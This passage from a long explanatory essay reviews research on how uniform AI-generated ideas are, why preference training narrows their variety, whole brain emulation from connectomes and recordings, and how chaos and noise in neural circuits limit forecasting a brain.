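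Two parts of Felin and Holweg's argument are stronger. In the Navier–Stokes and Jacobian cases, people chose the problem, and Felin and Holweg regard formulating a good problem as a higher form of intelligence than solving one. The agents in these cases could also check a proof by reasoning or by computer, whereas the Wrights had to build a wing and test it in moving air to find out whether it worked. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of what AI can do in fields where each test takes months and costs money. The AI agents of Jagadish and colleagues designed experiments and revised theories, but they worked with a simulator, on a narrow task that researchers had chosen.

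### How alike AI ideas are

If a council uses a model to predict what its residents would suggest, the model should produce popular, odd and bad ideas about as often as the residents would. Researchers have mostly measured how similar a model's ideas are to one another, which is a simpler test.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots. About 15% of the requests asked for brainstorming or ideas. They chose 100 requests and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. To compare the answers, they used software that converts each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Two texts have a similarity of 1 if their lists point in the same direction, and near 0 if the texts are unrelated.

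In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Another way of sampling tokens, designed to increase variety, helped only a little, with 61.2% of pairs of answers still having a similarity above 0.8.

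For comparison, Jiang and colleagues paired answers to unrelated requests and found similarities between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison is far too easy, because two people who each write a sentence about time will use some of the same words even if their ideas have nothing in common. They instead measured the similarity between answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief. To sort the answers by idea, they had a language model read them and, separately, grouped the answers' lists of numbers.

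| Pairs of answers | Share with a similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by their numbers) | 32% |
| Same request, any ideas (the figure from *Artificial Hivemind*) | 61.2% |

High similarity is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. But answers to the same request still passed the threshold two to three times as often as answers with different ideas, so ideas do repeat, though less than the original comparison suggested.

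Counting ideas directly is more informative. The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. A plot of 50 answers from each of 25 models showed two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with fifteen newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and used a language model to record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, followed by a sculptor in 18.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Some answers gave several metaphors; among those that gave only one, 85.1% used a river.

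So the two groups came partly from how the researchers had drawn the plot, but one idea still dominated. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it is a poor guide to the rest. The problem seems to persist in newer models. Across all twelve topics, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, much like the original finding. The river's share was somewhat higher, at 90.2%, in the earlier models' answers that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined, but those models were all open and the request was worded slightly differently.

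Rewording a prompt can make a model's ideas more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings. In one, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to work out what most language models would say and then do something else. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea on a topic fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that a language model could classify. However, the share of answers it couldn't classify, because they had no clear single idea, rose from 20% to around 40%.

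The number of different ideas barely changed. Schaeffer and colleagues used a measure that accounts for how often each idea occurs. Two equally common ideas count as 2, but if one makes up 90% of the answers and the other 10%, they count as 1.38, because the rarer one adds little variety. On this measure, the poet prompt raised the number of ideas from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The new wording mostly led the models to give their most common idea less often and to vary how they wrote.

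It also isn't clear how varied the answers should be. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and perhaps 80% of people would do so today. Neither study has human answers for comparison, so nobody can say whether 80.5% is too high or too low. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but didn't use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

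A prompt that asks for startling ideas could make a model less like a population, because ordinary people produce plenty of clichés. If 60 residents out of 100 would suggest turning the station into a café, a simulation that offers 100 different ideas is as wrong as one that offers 100 cafés. Better evidence that models are too uniform comes from studies that compared them with people, such as the Columbia test of digital twins. But those studies mostly compared answers to survey-style questions, and people may differ more, or less, when they have to come up with ideas.

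### Why training for preferred answers narrows the range

Assistant training explains part of the uniformity, since it made one Qwen model's answers much more alike. This is partly due to the mathematics of the training. Developers use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. They then adjust the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Ideally, the adjusted assistant's probability for each answer would be the base model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

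Suppose a base model compares time to a river and to a thief equally often, and 55% of people prefer the river. The usual method then scores the river higher by the natural logarithm of 55/45, or 0.20. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the river by e², or about 7.4, so the assistant chooses it 88% of the time, even though only 55% of people prefer it. A larger β would keep the assistant closer to the base model, preserving more of its variety but also more of its faults.

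Nobody in this example wanted less variety, but the raters judged one pair of answers at a time, so they couldn't object to the model using the same metaphor every day. The reward model also gives each answer a single score, even though 45% of people preferred the thief metaphor. Jiang and colleagues found evidence of this problem when they had 25 people judge each answer. Reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that were similar in overall quality but that people disagreed about.

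Models from different companies may resemble one another because they learned from much of the same text, including text that other models wrote, or because their raters have similar tastes. Jiang and colleagues couldn't separate these causes, because companies don't publish the details of how they train their models. If shared text is the main cause, asking five companies' models for ideas will add less variety than asking five people.

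### Predicting somebody's next idea

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI can predict the next idea a particular person will have. The closest results come from easier tasks. GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments well, but researchers had already thought of those experiments. Digital twins mostly answer questions that someone else wrote, often with a list of possible answers. Predicting Ruth's suggestion for the station is harder because there is no such list, and nobody knows beforehand whether she will suggest anything.

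An idea can also be partly predictable. Anyone who read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work in 2023 could have guessed that they would next try to make the force smooth, because that was the obvious gap between their result and the prize problem. Guessing their method would have been harder, because anyone who could describe it completely would already have made the discovery. The philosopher Karl Popper based a general argument about future knowledge on this point. Forecasts of a researcher's next topic may therefore be fairly accurate while forecasts of the idea itself fail.

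A fair test would have to separate predicting a researcher's ideas from predicting where their field is going. Suppose a model reads the published work of 200 researchers up to the end of 2025 and proposes ten ideas for each one's next paper. Judges who don't know which list belongs to whom find a match for 60 of the researchers. If the judges still find 50 matches after the lists are shuffled within each field, the model has mostly learned what the field is about to do. Only the other ten matches are evidence that it knows anything about the individual. The model's training must also have ended before the papers appeared, and the judges would need to decide in advance whether the same topic with a different method counts as a match.

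Such a test would probably go best for people who repeat themselves. A columnist who has blamed the council for the last twelve problems will probably blame it for the next one. The ideas that matter most are likely to be the hardest to predict, because they depart from what the person has done before. Experts have struggled even to predict when a discovery will happen in their field. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. Those were human forecasts about whole fields, so they aren't direct evidence of what an AI could predict from one person's notebooks and emails.

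Success in mathematics doesn't make up for the missing tests, because finding a proof is a different task from predicting a mathematician. A search for a proof can discard 650 failed ideas and keep the one that works, but a model of a mathematician would have to fail where she fails. A model of the whole profession would have to reproduce the approaches that led nowhere, in the proportions in which mathematicians try them. OpenAI's agents found the step that Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba were missing, but the agents' proof doesn't show whether the two of them would have found the same one, or what their colleagues would have tried instead.

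## Copying a brain in software

The models described so far mostly learned from what people say, write or choose. Whole brain emulation would start from the brain that produces those words and choices. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make up something plausible. A faithful emulation would recall the real memory or report that it had none, because it would copy whatever in the brain stores memories.

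### From living tissue to a running model

Researchers have tried these steps mainly on small animals. Ideally, they first record the activity of the animal's neurons while it is alive. They then preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. The images show the brain's structure at one moment but none of its activity. Because the process destroys the brain, researchers cannot go back to record anything they missed.

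Next, software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the tracing where it has joined two cells or split one. The finished wiring map, or connectome, lists which neurons connect and through how many synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Some tracing errors remain. Electron microscopy also reveals little about molecules, such as the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly a signal acts on a cell. It often misses gap junctions, which link two cells electrically.

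Researchers then have to work out how each cell and connection behaves. A map might show 20 synapses from neuron A to neuron B, but not how far B's voltage rises when A fires. Recordings help, but if A and B always fire together, A may be driving B, or a third neuron may be driving both. Researchers can test this by switching on A alone, which they do with light in small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings and a wiring map from the same individual are exceptionally rare, so modelers often borrow values from other animals or assume that all neurons of one type behave alike.

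When the model runs, a computer repeatedly updates the state of every neuron and passes signals along the connections. Most current models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Many also keep the connections fixed. A human emulation with fixed connections might hold a normal conversation but remember nothing of it the next day.

Finally, the model needs a simulated or robotic body and an environment. Without them it has nothing to sense and no way to act. A simplified body leaves out hormones, hunger and tiredness unless somebody models those too. An error in a simulated leg also changes what the simulated brain senses next.

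### Whether fine detail averages out

Brain emulation depends on whether brains can be coarse-grained, which means replacing fine detail with a simpler description that keeps what matters at a larger scale. Coarse-graining works for the air in a tyre. A mechanic can check the pressure without tracking each molecule, because pressure depends only on the molecules' combined effect.

Suppose a neuron has 10,000 ion channels, tiny gates in its membrane, and each is open half the time at random. On average 5,000 are open, and the number typically varies by about 50, or 1%. A model can usually replace the channels with their average. But if the neuron is so close to firing that a 1% difference matters, the model may wrongly predict whether it fires, and the error can spread to connected neurons. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) treats this as one of the biggest problems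 for emulation, and argues that in some parts of the brain, chaos may prevent finer detail from averaging out at any scale.

The level of detail also determines how much computing power an emulation needs. AI Impacts collects these estimates for the human brain:

| What the estimate covers | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| John von Neumann's early estimate (1958) | 10¹¹ |
| Signals between neurons | 10¹² to 10¹⁷ |
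| Signals between neurons, and some of the processing inside each neuron | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ |
| Proteins and other small structures in the cell | about 10²¹ |
| The random motion of molecules | 10⁴³ |

The estimates in the second row multiply the number of synapses by how often neurons fire. If 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one signal a second, and each signal takes one operation, the total is 10¹⁴ operations a second. The third row allows for neurons that do more than add up their inputs. The simulation in the last row is infeasible because it would need about 10²⁵ large supercomputers, each performing about 10¹⁸ operations a second.

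In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. As AI Impacts (2015) summarises them, a network of simple firing neurons would need 10¹⁸ operations a second, a model of the cells' detailed electrical behaviour 10²², and one that included their metabolism 10²⁵. Most of the experts in Sandberg and Bostrom's informal poll also chose somewhere in this range. Nobody knows which level is necessary. A forecasting model from the Future of Humanity Institute draws the level at random from a distribution centred on detailed electrical behaviour, then calculates the computing power.

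*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computing it would take to perform tasks as well as a brain does, which is an easier target than copying one. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough. One way to make such an estimate is to work out how much computing a program needs to do the retina's job, then scale up to the whole brain. But a program can do that job without copying the retina's cells, so this kind of estimate doesn't show how much computing it would take to copy a particular person.

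### Models built from wiring maps

The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. That map took 15 years to make and combined data from several worms. Yet no model reproduces everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a project that began in 2011, has simulated basic crawling, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that signals in its model run from the nervous system to the body but not back.

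BAAIWorm, from 2024, added that feedback. It models 136 of the neurons and a body with 96 muscles, and it moves towards a chemical source in a realistic zigzag. Its developers could check only five of the model neurons against electrical recordings of single cells. They adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real worms, but the correlations between pairs of neurons were still typically off by about 0.28 (a mean squared error of 0.076).

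The worm's brain is hard to simulate partly because its neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread outside the synapses. In one experiment, researchers switched on individual neurons and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring. Two worms of the same age can also differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections.

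A wiring map has been much more useful for the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled the fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. When one neuron signals another, it raises or lowers the second neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses connecting them. Between signals, the voltage drifts back to its resting level. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The team took almost all the model's values from earlier research and had to choose only the strength of a single synapse.

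The researchers then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons to see whether this would fire a neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. It did in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled strengths. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, although other biologists had linked them to attraction. Tests on live flies confirmed the prediction.

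Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% were right. But many of these were easy to get right. In the largest set of tests, they activated 106 types of neuron in live flies, and only 14 types made the flies extend the proboscis. Always predicting no response would have been right 87% of the time, compared with 95% for the model. The model was still far more useful, because it correctly identified 10 of the 14 types and wrongly predicted a response for only one other. On the predictions outside this set, its accuracy was 84%.

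The model did badly with some inhibitory neurons, which quiet other cells. Its neurons are all silent until something activates them, so an inhibitory neuron activated alone has nothing to quiet. The model also leaves out neuromodulators and the fly's internal state. The tests covered feeding and antenna grooming, so they don't show how well the model could predict what a fly will do next.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found another way to estimate what a wiring map leaves out. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with 734 unknown values for the properties of cells and synapses. They set these values by training the network to detect motion in videos, which this part of the fly's brain is thought to do, rather than by using recordings. They trained 50 versions and focused on the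 ten that did the task best. The median prediction of those ten correctly identified whether a cell responds more strongly to light getting brighter or dimmer for all 32 cell types where biologists already knew the answer.

When random values replaced the trained ones, the wiring still predicted this preference well, but it poorly predicted the direction of motion each cell responds to. Knowing a circuit's purpose can therefore make up for some missing measurements. This approach is harder to apply to a human brain, because nobody can define the task of the circuits that help someone choose between two jobs as precisely as they can define motion detection.

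In March 2026, the company Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. It had connected Shiu's model to a simulated body, and *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) credited the result with 91% "behavior accuracy". Shiu's tests, which did not involve a simulated body, had produced the same figure. The wiring map didn't include the fly's body, so Eon could not trace the motor neurons. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Andregg explains that the company instead connected the simulated body to brain activity known to accompany certain movements.

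Two weeks later, another team used a network based on the worm's wiring to control a simulated fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. If a worm's wiring can make a fly's body crawl, realistic movement is weak evidence that a brain model is correct. Carboncopies, which promotes brain emulation, responded to Eon's announcement by calling for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success.

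A newer map should help with the missing motor neurons. In September 2026, the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* described a map of about 166,000 neurons. It covers the brain and nerve cord of one male fly, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*. Information about the muscles and connection strengths still has to come from other data.

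Even a complete map of a brain's wiring can leave open how far signals spread through it. Some analyses of the fly's wiring found short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread widely. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* modelled the activity that the wiring would produce and found that the activity mostly stayed within small, independent circuits. The paper concludes that researchers will have to disturb neurons in living flies to measure how far signals spread.

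### Models fitted to recordings

Other models learn directly from recordings of brain activity, often without any wiring map. As with Centaur, a high score doesn't show that they work the way a brain does.

Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could forecast neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues report that forecasting 180 time steps (about two minutes) instead of 20 would take roughly 30 times as much data. Another team trained a model on two hours of recordings from about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish. The model worked best over short periods, and adding data from two other fish didn't improve it. Researchers are also mapping the first fish's wiring, which will let them test directly how much a wiring map improves the forecasts.

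The largest detailed wiring map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers had also recorded neurons in that piece of cortex while the mouse watched videos. A team led by the neuroscientist Andreas Tolias trained a neural network on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice. The network predicted responses to new videos, and needed only a little extra training to do the same for a new mouse. Predicting how visual neurons respond to an image is a much narrower task than predicting what the mouse will do.

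In people, recordings of the whole brain usually come from functional MRI. This measures changes in blood oxygen, so it registers activity several seconds late and blurs together huge numbers of neurons. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model that Meta trained on about 450 hours of these scans from 25 people, most of whom were watching videos or listening to speech. Existing AI models first convert the images, sound and words into numbers, which TRIBE v2 uses to predict activity across the brain.

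The team then tested it on 695 other people. On the best data, its predictions had a correlation of close to 0.4 with the group's average response. The median participant's own scan correlated with that average only about half as strongly, probably because a single scan is so noisy. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation (0.4²), though some of the rest is noise that no model could predict.

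TRIBE v2 predicted individuals less well than the group, much as digital twins do. Fine-tuning it on up to an hour of a person's scans improved its predictions, which scored two to four times as high as those of a simpler model trained only on that person. TRIBE v2 also reproduced some classic findings, such as which brain area responds to faces. *RABBiT* (2026) reports that its model of responses to speech made better predictions than TRIBE v2 in visual areas, but the participants were only listening, so TRIBE v2 had no video input.

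These scores measure how people respond to a film or a story. When someone sits in silence and thinks about a job offer, the model has no input. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether such models will explain the brain or only predict it, and whether the models need to include a body. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a published exchange on both questions between Bing Wen Brunton, who worked on the worm–fly hybrid, and Patrick Mineault.

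Other models represent each person's brain as a small number of regions. The Chinese news report *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026) describes "digital twin brains" of 6,986 people in 16 countries. Each twin has 90 connected regions, and the researchers adjusted its equations until its simulated scan resembled a real scan of the person at rest. The models revealed differences between healthy people and people with conditions such as Alzheimer's disease. The team has not yet tested whether the models can predict how an individual will change.

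Zanichelli and colleagues also mention simulations with nearly as many neurons as the human brain. These use simplified neurons and mainly test whether the hardware can run a simulation that large. They can't be copies of anybody's brain, because nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole human brain. The largest piece mapped in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

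### What faster research could change

An AI system that speeds up research could help most by analysing data that researchers already have. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, correction with newer software costs about as much as imaging, at least for pieces of about a cubic millimetre. If that held for the whole brain, the total would drop from at least $7.2 billion to $400–600 million.

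AI could also search for better models of neurons and compress the brain images, which for a human brain would otherwise fill at least two billion terabytes. It could add a great deal of labour to a small field, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Computing power may not be the main obstacle to emulating a mouse brain. A simulation with simple model neurons would need about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which a single modern graphics chip can manage, although it would also need one to two terabytes of memory, spread over several chips.

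Measurements are harder to speed up. The 2023 plan for the mouse brain would keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. More or faster microscopes would shorten this, but recording a living brain is more difficult. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually at the same time. In mice the limit is about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain, and the usual method is too slow to catch every signal. An AI system could design better sensors, but somebody would still have to build them, put them in an animal and wait while they record its brain activity. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to spend five years collecting new data to train a model of the human brain.

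Zanichelli and colleagues recommend learning how structure relates to activity in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and applying the results to larger brains. If AI found a reliable way to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules, a human emulation might not need recordings of every cell. Researchers would still have to check the method on living human neurons, which may differ from a fly's in important ways. They would also have to make any recordings of the particular person before the scan. If the emulation then lost its temper far more often than the person had, they could not re-examine the brain to find which connection they had got wrong.

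## Chaos in the brain

Even an emulation with every connection right would start from a slightly wrong state, because no scan or recording captures the voltage of every neuron exactly. If the brain is chaotic, that error will grow exponentially until the copy and the original behave differently, even though both follow the same rules.

### How fast an error grows

If the error at the start is d, then after a time t it has grown to about d × e^(λt). The number λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast two nearly identical states separate. If λ is negative, they come together instead. A forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Setting the grown error equal to that tolerance and solving for the time gives the forecast horizon:

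horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance / initial error)

Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error, each halving of that error extends the horizon by only a fixed amount of time, (ln 2)/λ. This is the Lyapunov time per bit, since a measurement that is twice as fine has one more binary digit, and the benefit of that digit is lost in the time it takes an error to double.

AI Impacts analyses an idealised game of pinball, in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks with radii of 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm between them. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected path, it hits a part of the disk that faces a slightly different way, so it leaves at a slightly different angle. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2 × 5 / 2, or 5. After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244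 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, is then at least 2.4 cm, which is enough for the ball to miss a disk that it should have hit in the middle.

If a very good camera could locate the ball to within a hundredth of a millimetre, we could predict nearly five bounces. Locating it to within the width of an atom, which is 100,000 times as precise, would add only about seven more. Predicting much further is impossible even in principle, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain.

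If a forecast of a brain circuit loses one bit of precision every 10 milliseconds, measuring the circuit's state a thousand times more finely adds about ten bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and extends the forecast by about 0.1 seconds. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) gives a Lyapunov time of 5 to 10 milliseconds per bit for cells in the guinea pig inferior olive, part of the brainstem, and 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per bit for the human brain during an epileptic seizure. The table shows how much a better measurement would extend the forecast at two speeds within those ranges.

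| Improvement in the measurement | Extra time at 10 milliseconds per bit | Extra time at 0.4 seconds per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times finer | 0.03 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 1,000 times finer | 0.1 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 1 million times finer | 0.2 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 1 billion times finer | 0.3 seconds | 12 seconds |

These figures are for forecasts of the circuit's detailed state. Forecasts of what the animal does may last much longer. The growth law also holds only while the error is small, because a neuron's voltage can't be wrong by more than the range of voltages it can have.

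Chaos amplifies small disturbances, and the brain constantly produces random ones, called noise. When a signal reaches a synapse, the synapse often fails to release any of the chemical that would pass it on. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites a release probability of about 50% for one type of connection in slices of rat cortex, and an estimate of about 10% for the same type in a living brain. A measurement of the brain at one moment therefore could not give a perfect forecast unless it captured the molecular events that determine which synapses fail.

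### One extra spike

Neurons communicate in spikes, brief jumps in voltage that either happen or don't, so the smallest disturbance one neuron can pass to another is one extra or missing spike. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from inside neurons in the part of rat cortex that handles touch from the whiskers, and calculated that a single extra spike produces about 28 more in the neurons it reaches. They also found that one spike detectably raised the firing rate of the surrounding network.

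They then calculated that this amplification would make each neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts without any outside cause. A brain with that much noise can't easily rely on the exact timing of single spikes, so London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code, which encodes information in the number of spikes over a period. Alternatively, many neurons could fire together to produce a voltage jump too large for the noise to hide, but the researchers rarely saw such jumps.

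If each of the 28 extra spikes produced 28 of its own, there would be nearly 22,000 after three steps, and the animal would presumably have a seizure. Something must cancel the extra spikes, most likely inhibitory neurons. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues (2020) also point out that most experiments of this kind, including London's, used anaesthetised animals, and anaesthesia changes how the cortex responds.

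In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026) used patterned light to make one chosen neuron fire in the visual cortex of awake, resting mice, usually adding between one and seven spikes. They watched 100 to 300 of its neighbours through a microscope, and repeated the test 100 to 150 times for each of 54 neurons. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours were firing more than before, and fewer than 1% were firing less. By chance, the statistical test would have picked out about 2.5% of neighbours as firing more and 2.5% as firing less. Earlier estimates for this layer of mouse cortex were that a spike affects fewer than 1% of nearby neurons.

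The response grew much more slowly than the disturbance. It rose roughly as the number of added spikes to the power of 0.28, so seven spikes had only about 1.7 times the effect of one.

Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether the neighbours' activity showed which neuron had been stimulated. In seven experiments they stimulated up to ten neurons in mixed order, and trained a program to identify the stimulated neuron from the activity of the others. It was right about 60% of the time, compared with 10 to 25% for guessing. The information was spread widely, since they had to remove between 10 and 70% of the most useful neurons before the program did no better than guessing. But it was short-lived, and accuracy fell quickly once the light went off.

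To explain this, they simulated a critical network of 90,000 neurons, meaning one in which each spike leads on average to about one more. If the average is lower, disturbances die out close to where they start, and if it is higher, the activity sustains itself whatever the input. The model reproduced both the 0.28 power and the most accurate identification of the source only near the critical point. Just 16% of the model neurons that responded had a direct connection from the stimulated one, so most of the effect travelled through intermediate cells. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, which describes another experiment with patterned light, suggests that such effects may travel a long way. Researchers drove small groups of neurons in one visual area and found cells up to millimetres away, some of them in other areas, that fired more or less than usual.

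### Rerunning the same moment

Ribeiro's experiment shows that the cortex is sensitive to a few spikes, but it doesn't show that the cortex is chaotic. The measured response was an average over many trials, and it faded. An average can return to normal even if each trial continues along a different path from the one it would have taken. Detecting that difference would require running the same moment twice, once with the extra spike and once without. Nobody can do this with a living brain, but it is easy with a model.

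Nolte and colleagues simulated a small piece of rat cortex in detail, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the complete state of the simulation and restarted it twice, changing only the random numbers that determined, for example, which synapses failed. The difference between the two runs' voltages reached more than half its eventual size within 20 milliseconds. After about 400 milliseconds, the runs were no more alike than two that had started from different states.

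Next, they fixed the random numbers so that the noise was identical in both runs, and added a single spike to one of them. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. Two runs that differed only by a tiny current also diverged, although the current at first moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds. When they kept the noise but stopped neurons from reacting to one another's changes, the voltages differed less in the long run. In this model, the noise starts the divergence and the chaotic network enlarges it.

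Other models suggest that asking whether the cortex is chaotic may be too simple. In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) simulated networks of simplified inhibitory neurons and calculated every Lyapunov exponent. All were negative except the one for shifts in time, which is always zero. These networks are therefore stable by the usual definition, and very small changes to the voltages died away. But deleting a single spike moved the network onto a path that separated exponentially from the original.

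The firing rate gave almost no sign of this. The neurons that missed an inhibitory signal fired slightly sooner, which inhibited others, and the network made up for the missing spike with one extra spike somewhere else. The total stayed the same while the pattern of which neuron fired when became completely different within milliseconds. (The model's neurons affect each other instantly, so real tissue would probably take longer.)

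Monteforte and Wolf picture the network's possible histories as a tangle of narrow tubes. A disturbance too small to push the network out of its tube dies away, but a larger one pushes it into a neighbouring tube that leads to a different history. With the same number of connections per neuron, a network with 100 times as many neurons has tubes a tenth as wide, so in a brain-sized network the tubes might give very little protection against disturbances. The result also shows a limit of the growth law, since λ describes infinitesimal errors and a spike isn't infinitesimal.

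How chaotic a network is also depends on how abruptly its neurons fire. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, varied how abruptly a model neuron's voltage rises at the start of a spike. More abrupt spikes make each neuron more unstable at the moment it fires, and up to a point they made the network more chaotic. Beyond that point, the chaos declined because neurons spent so little time on the verge of firing that inputs rarely arrived then. The network had long, nearly stable periods with short bursts of intense instability, each involving a few neurons. The same thing happened in a model of a full column of cortex with 77,169 neurons, and Engelken and colleagues think that real cortical neurons fire abruptly enough to behave this way.

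If chaos in the cortex rises and falls as it did in the model, a single Lyapunov time describes the cortex poorly. A forecast might stay fairly accurate through a less chaotic period, then fail almost at once when the chaos increases. Ordinary recordings would not reveal these shifts, because firing rates and irregularity hardly changed in the model when the level of chaos did.

Other results depend on the strength of the connections. In *A Minimal Network of Brain Dynamics* (2025), which models excitatory and inhibitory neurons, chaos usually appeared only at settings that no real network could have, although some biologically realistic settings did produce it. Inhibition generally delayed the chaos. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) mathematically analyzes a simpler kind of model, in which chaos begins once the connections exceed a critical strength. Above that strength,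 the network produces uncertainty at a rate proportional to its number of neurons, so keeping track of a network twice as large takes twice as many bits of new information per second.

### Neurons that respond reliably

Some of what looks like noise in the brain is the effect of things experimenters didn't measure. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice that were using a single whisker to find a pole. They filmed the whisker at 1,000 frames a second, so they knew when each touch happened and how hard it was. They measured variability with the Fano factor, which is the variance of a neuron's spike count divided by the average count. It is 1 for spikes that arrive completely at random.

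| How they counted the spikes | Average Fano factor |
|---|---|
| Over the whole time the pole was within reach | 6.57 |
| In the 38 milliseconds or so after each touch | 1.37 |
| In the best 10 milliseconds soon after each touch | 0.73 |
| The same, comparing only similar touches | 0.54 |

A neuron that seemed erratic over a whole trial was responding quite consistently to touches, which varied from trial to trial. About 71% of the spikes in this layer came shortly after a touch. Hires and colleagues calculated that the pooled activity of only 15 such neurons would be enough to detect 95% of touches.

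They describe these responses as almost noiseless, because the Fano factor was close to the lowest value possible. But spikes come in whole numbers, so that lowest value can be above zero. Suppose a neuron fires once after half of the touches and not at all after the rest. Its average is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25, so its Fano factor is 0.5, the minimum for that average. The Fano factor would be the same if a coin toss decided each time whether the neuron fired. The measurement shows that these neurons don't add extra spikes at random, but not that anyone could predict whether a particular touch will produce a spike.

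The result may not apply to the rest of the cortex either. Hires and colleagues chose this layer partly because nearly all its long-range input comes from the senses. In layer 5, a little deeper, only 24% of spikes came shortly after a touch. Neurons there receive signals from many sources, and until someone can record all those signals, we won't know whether the neurons' firing is orderly.

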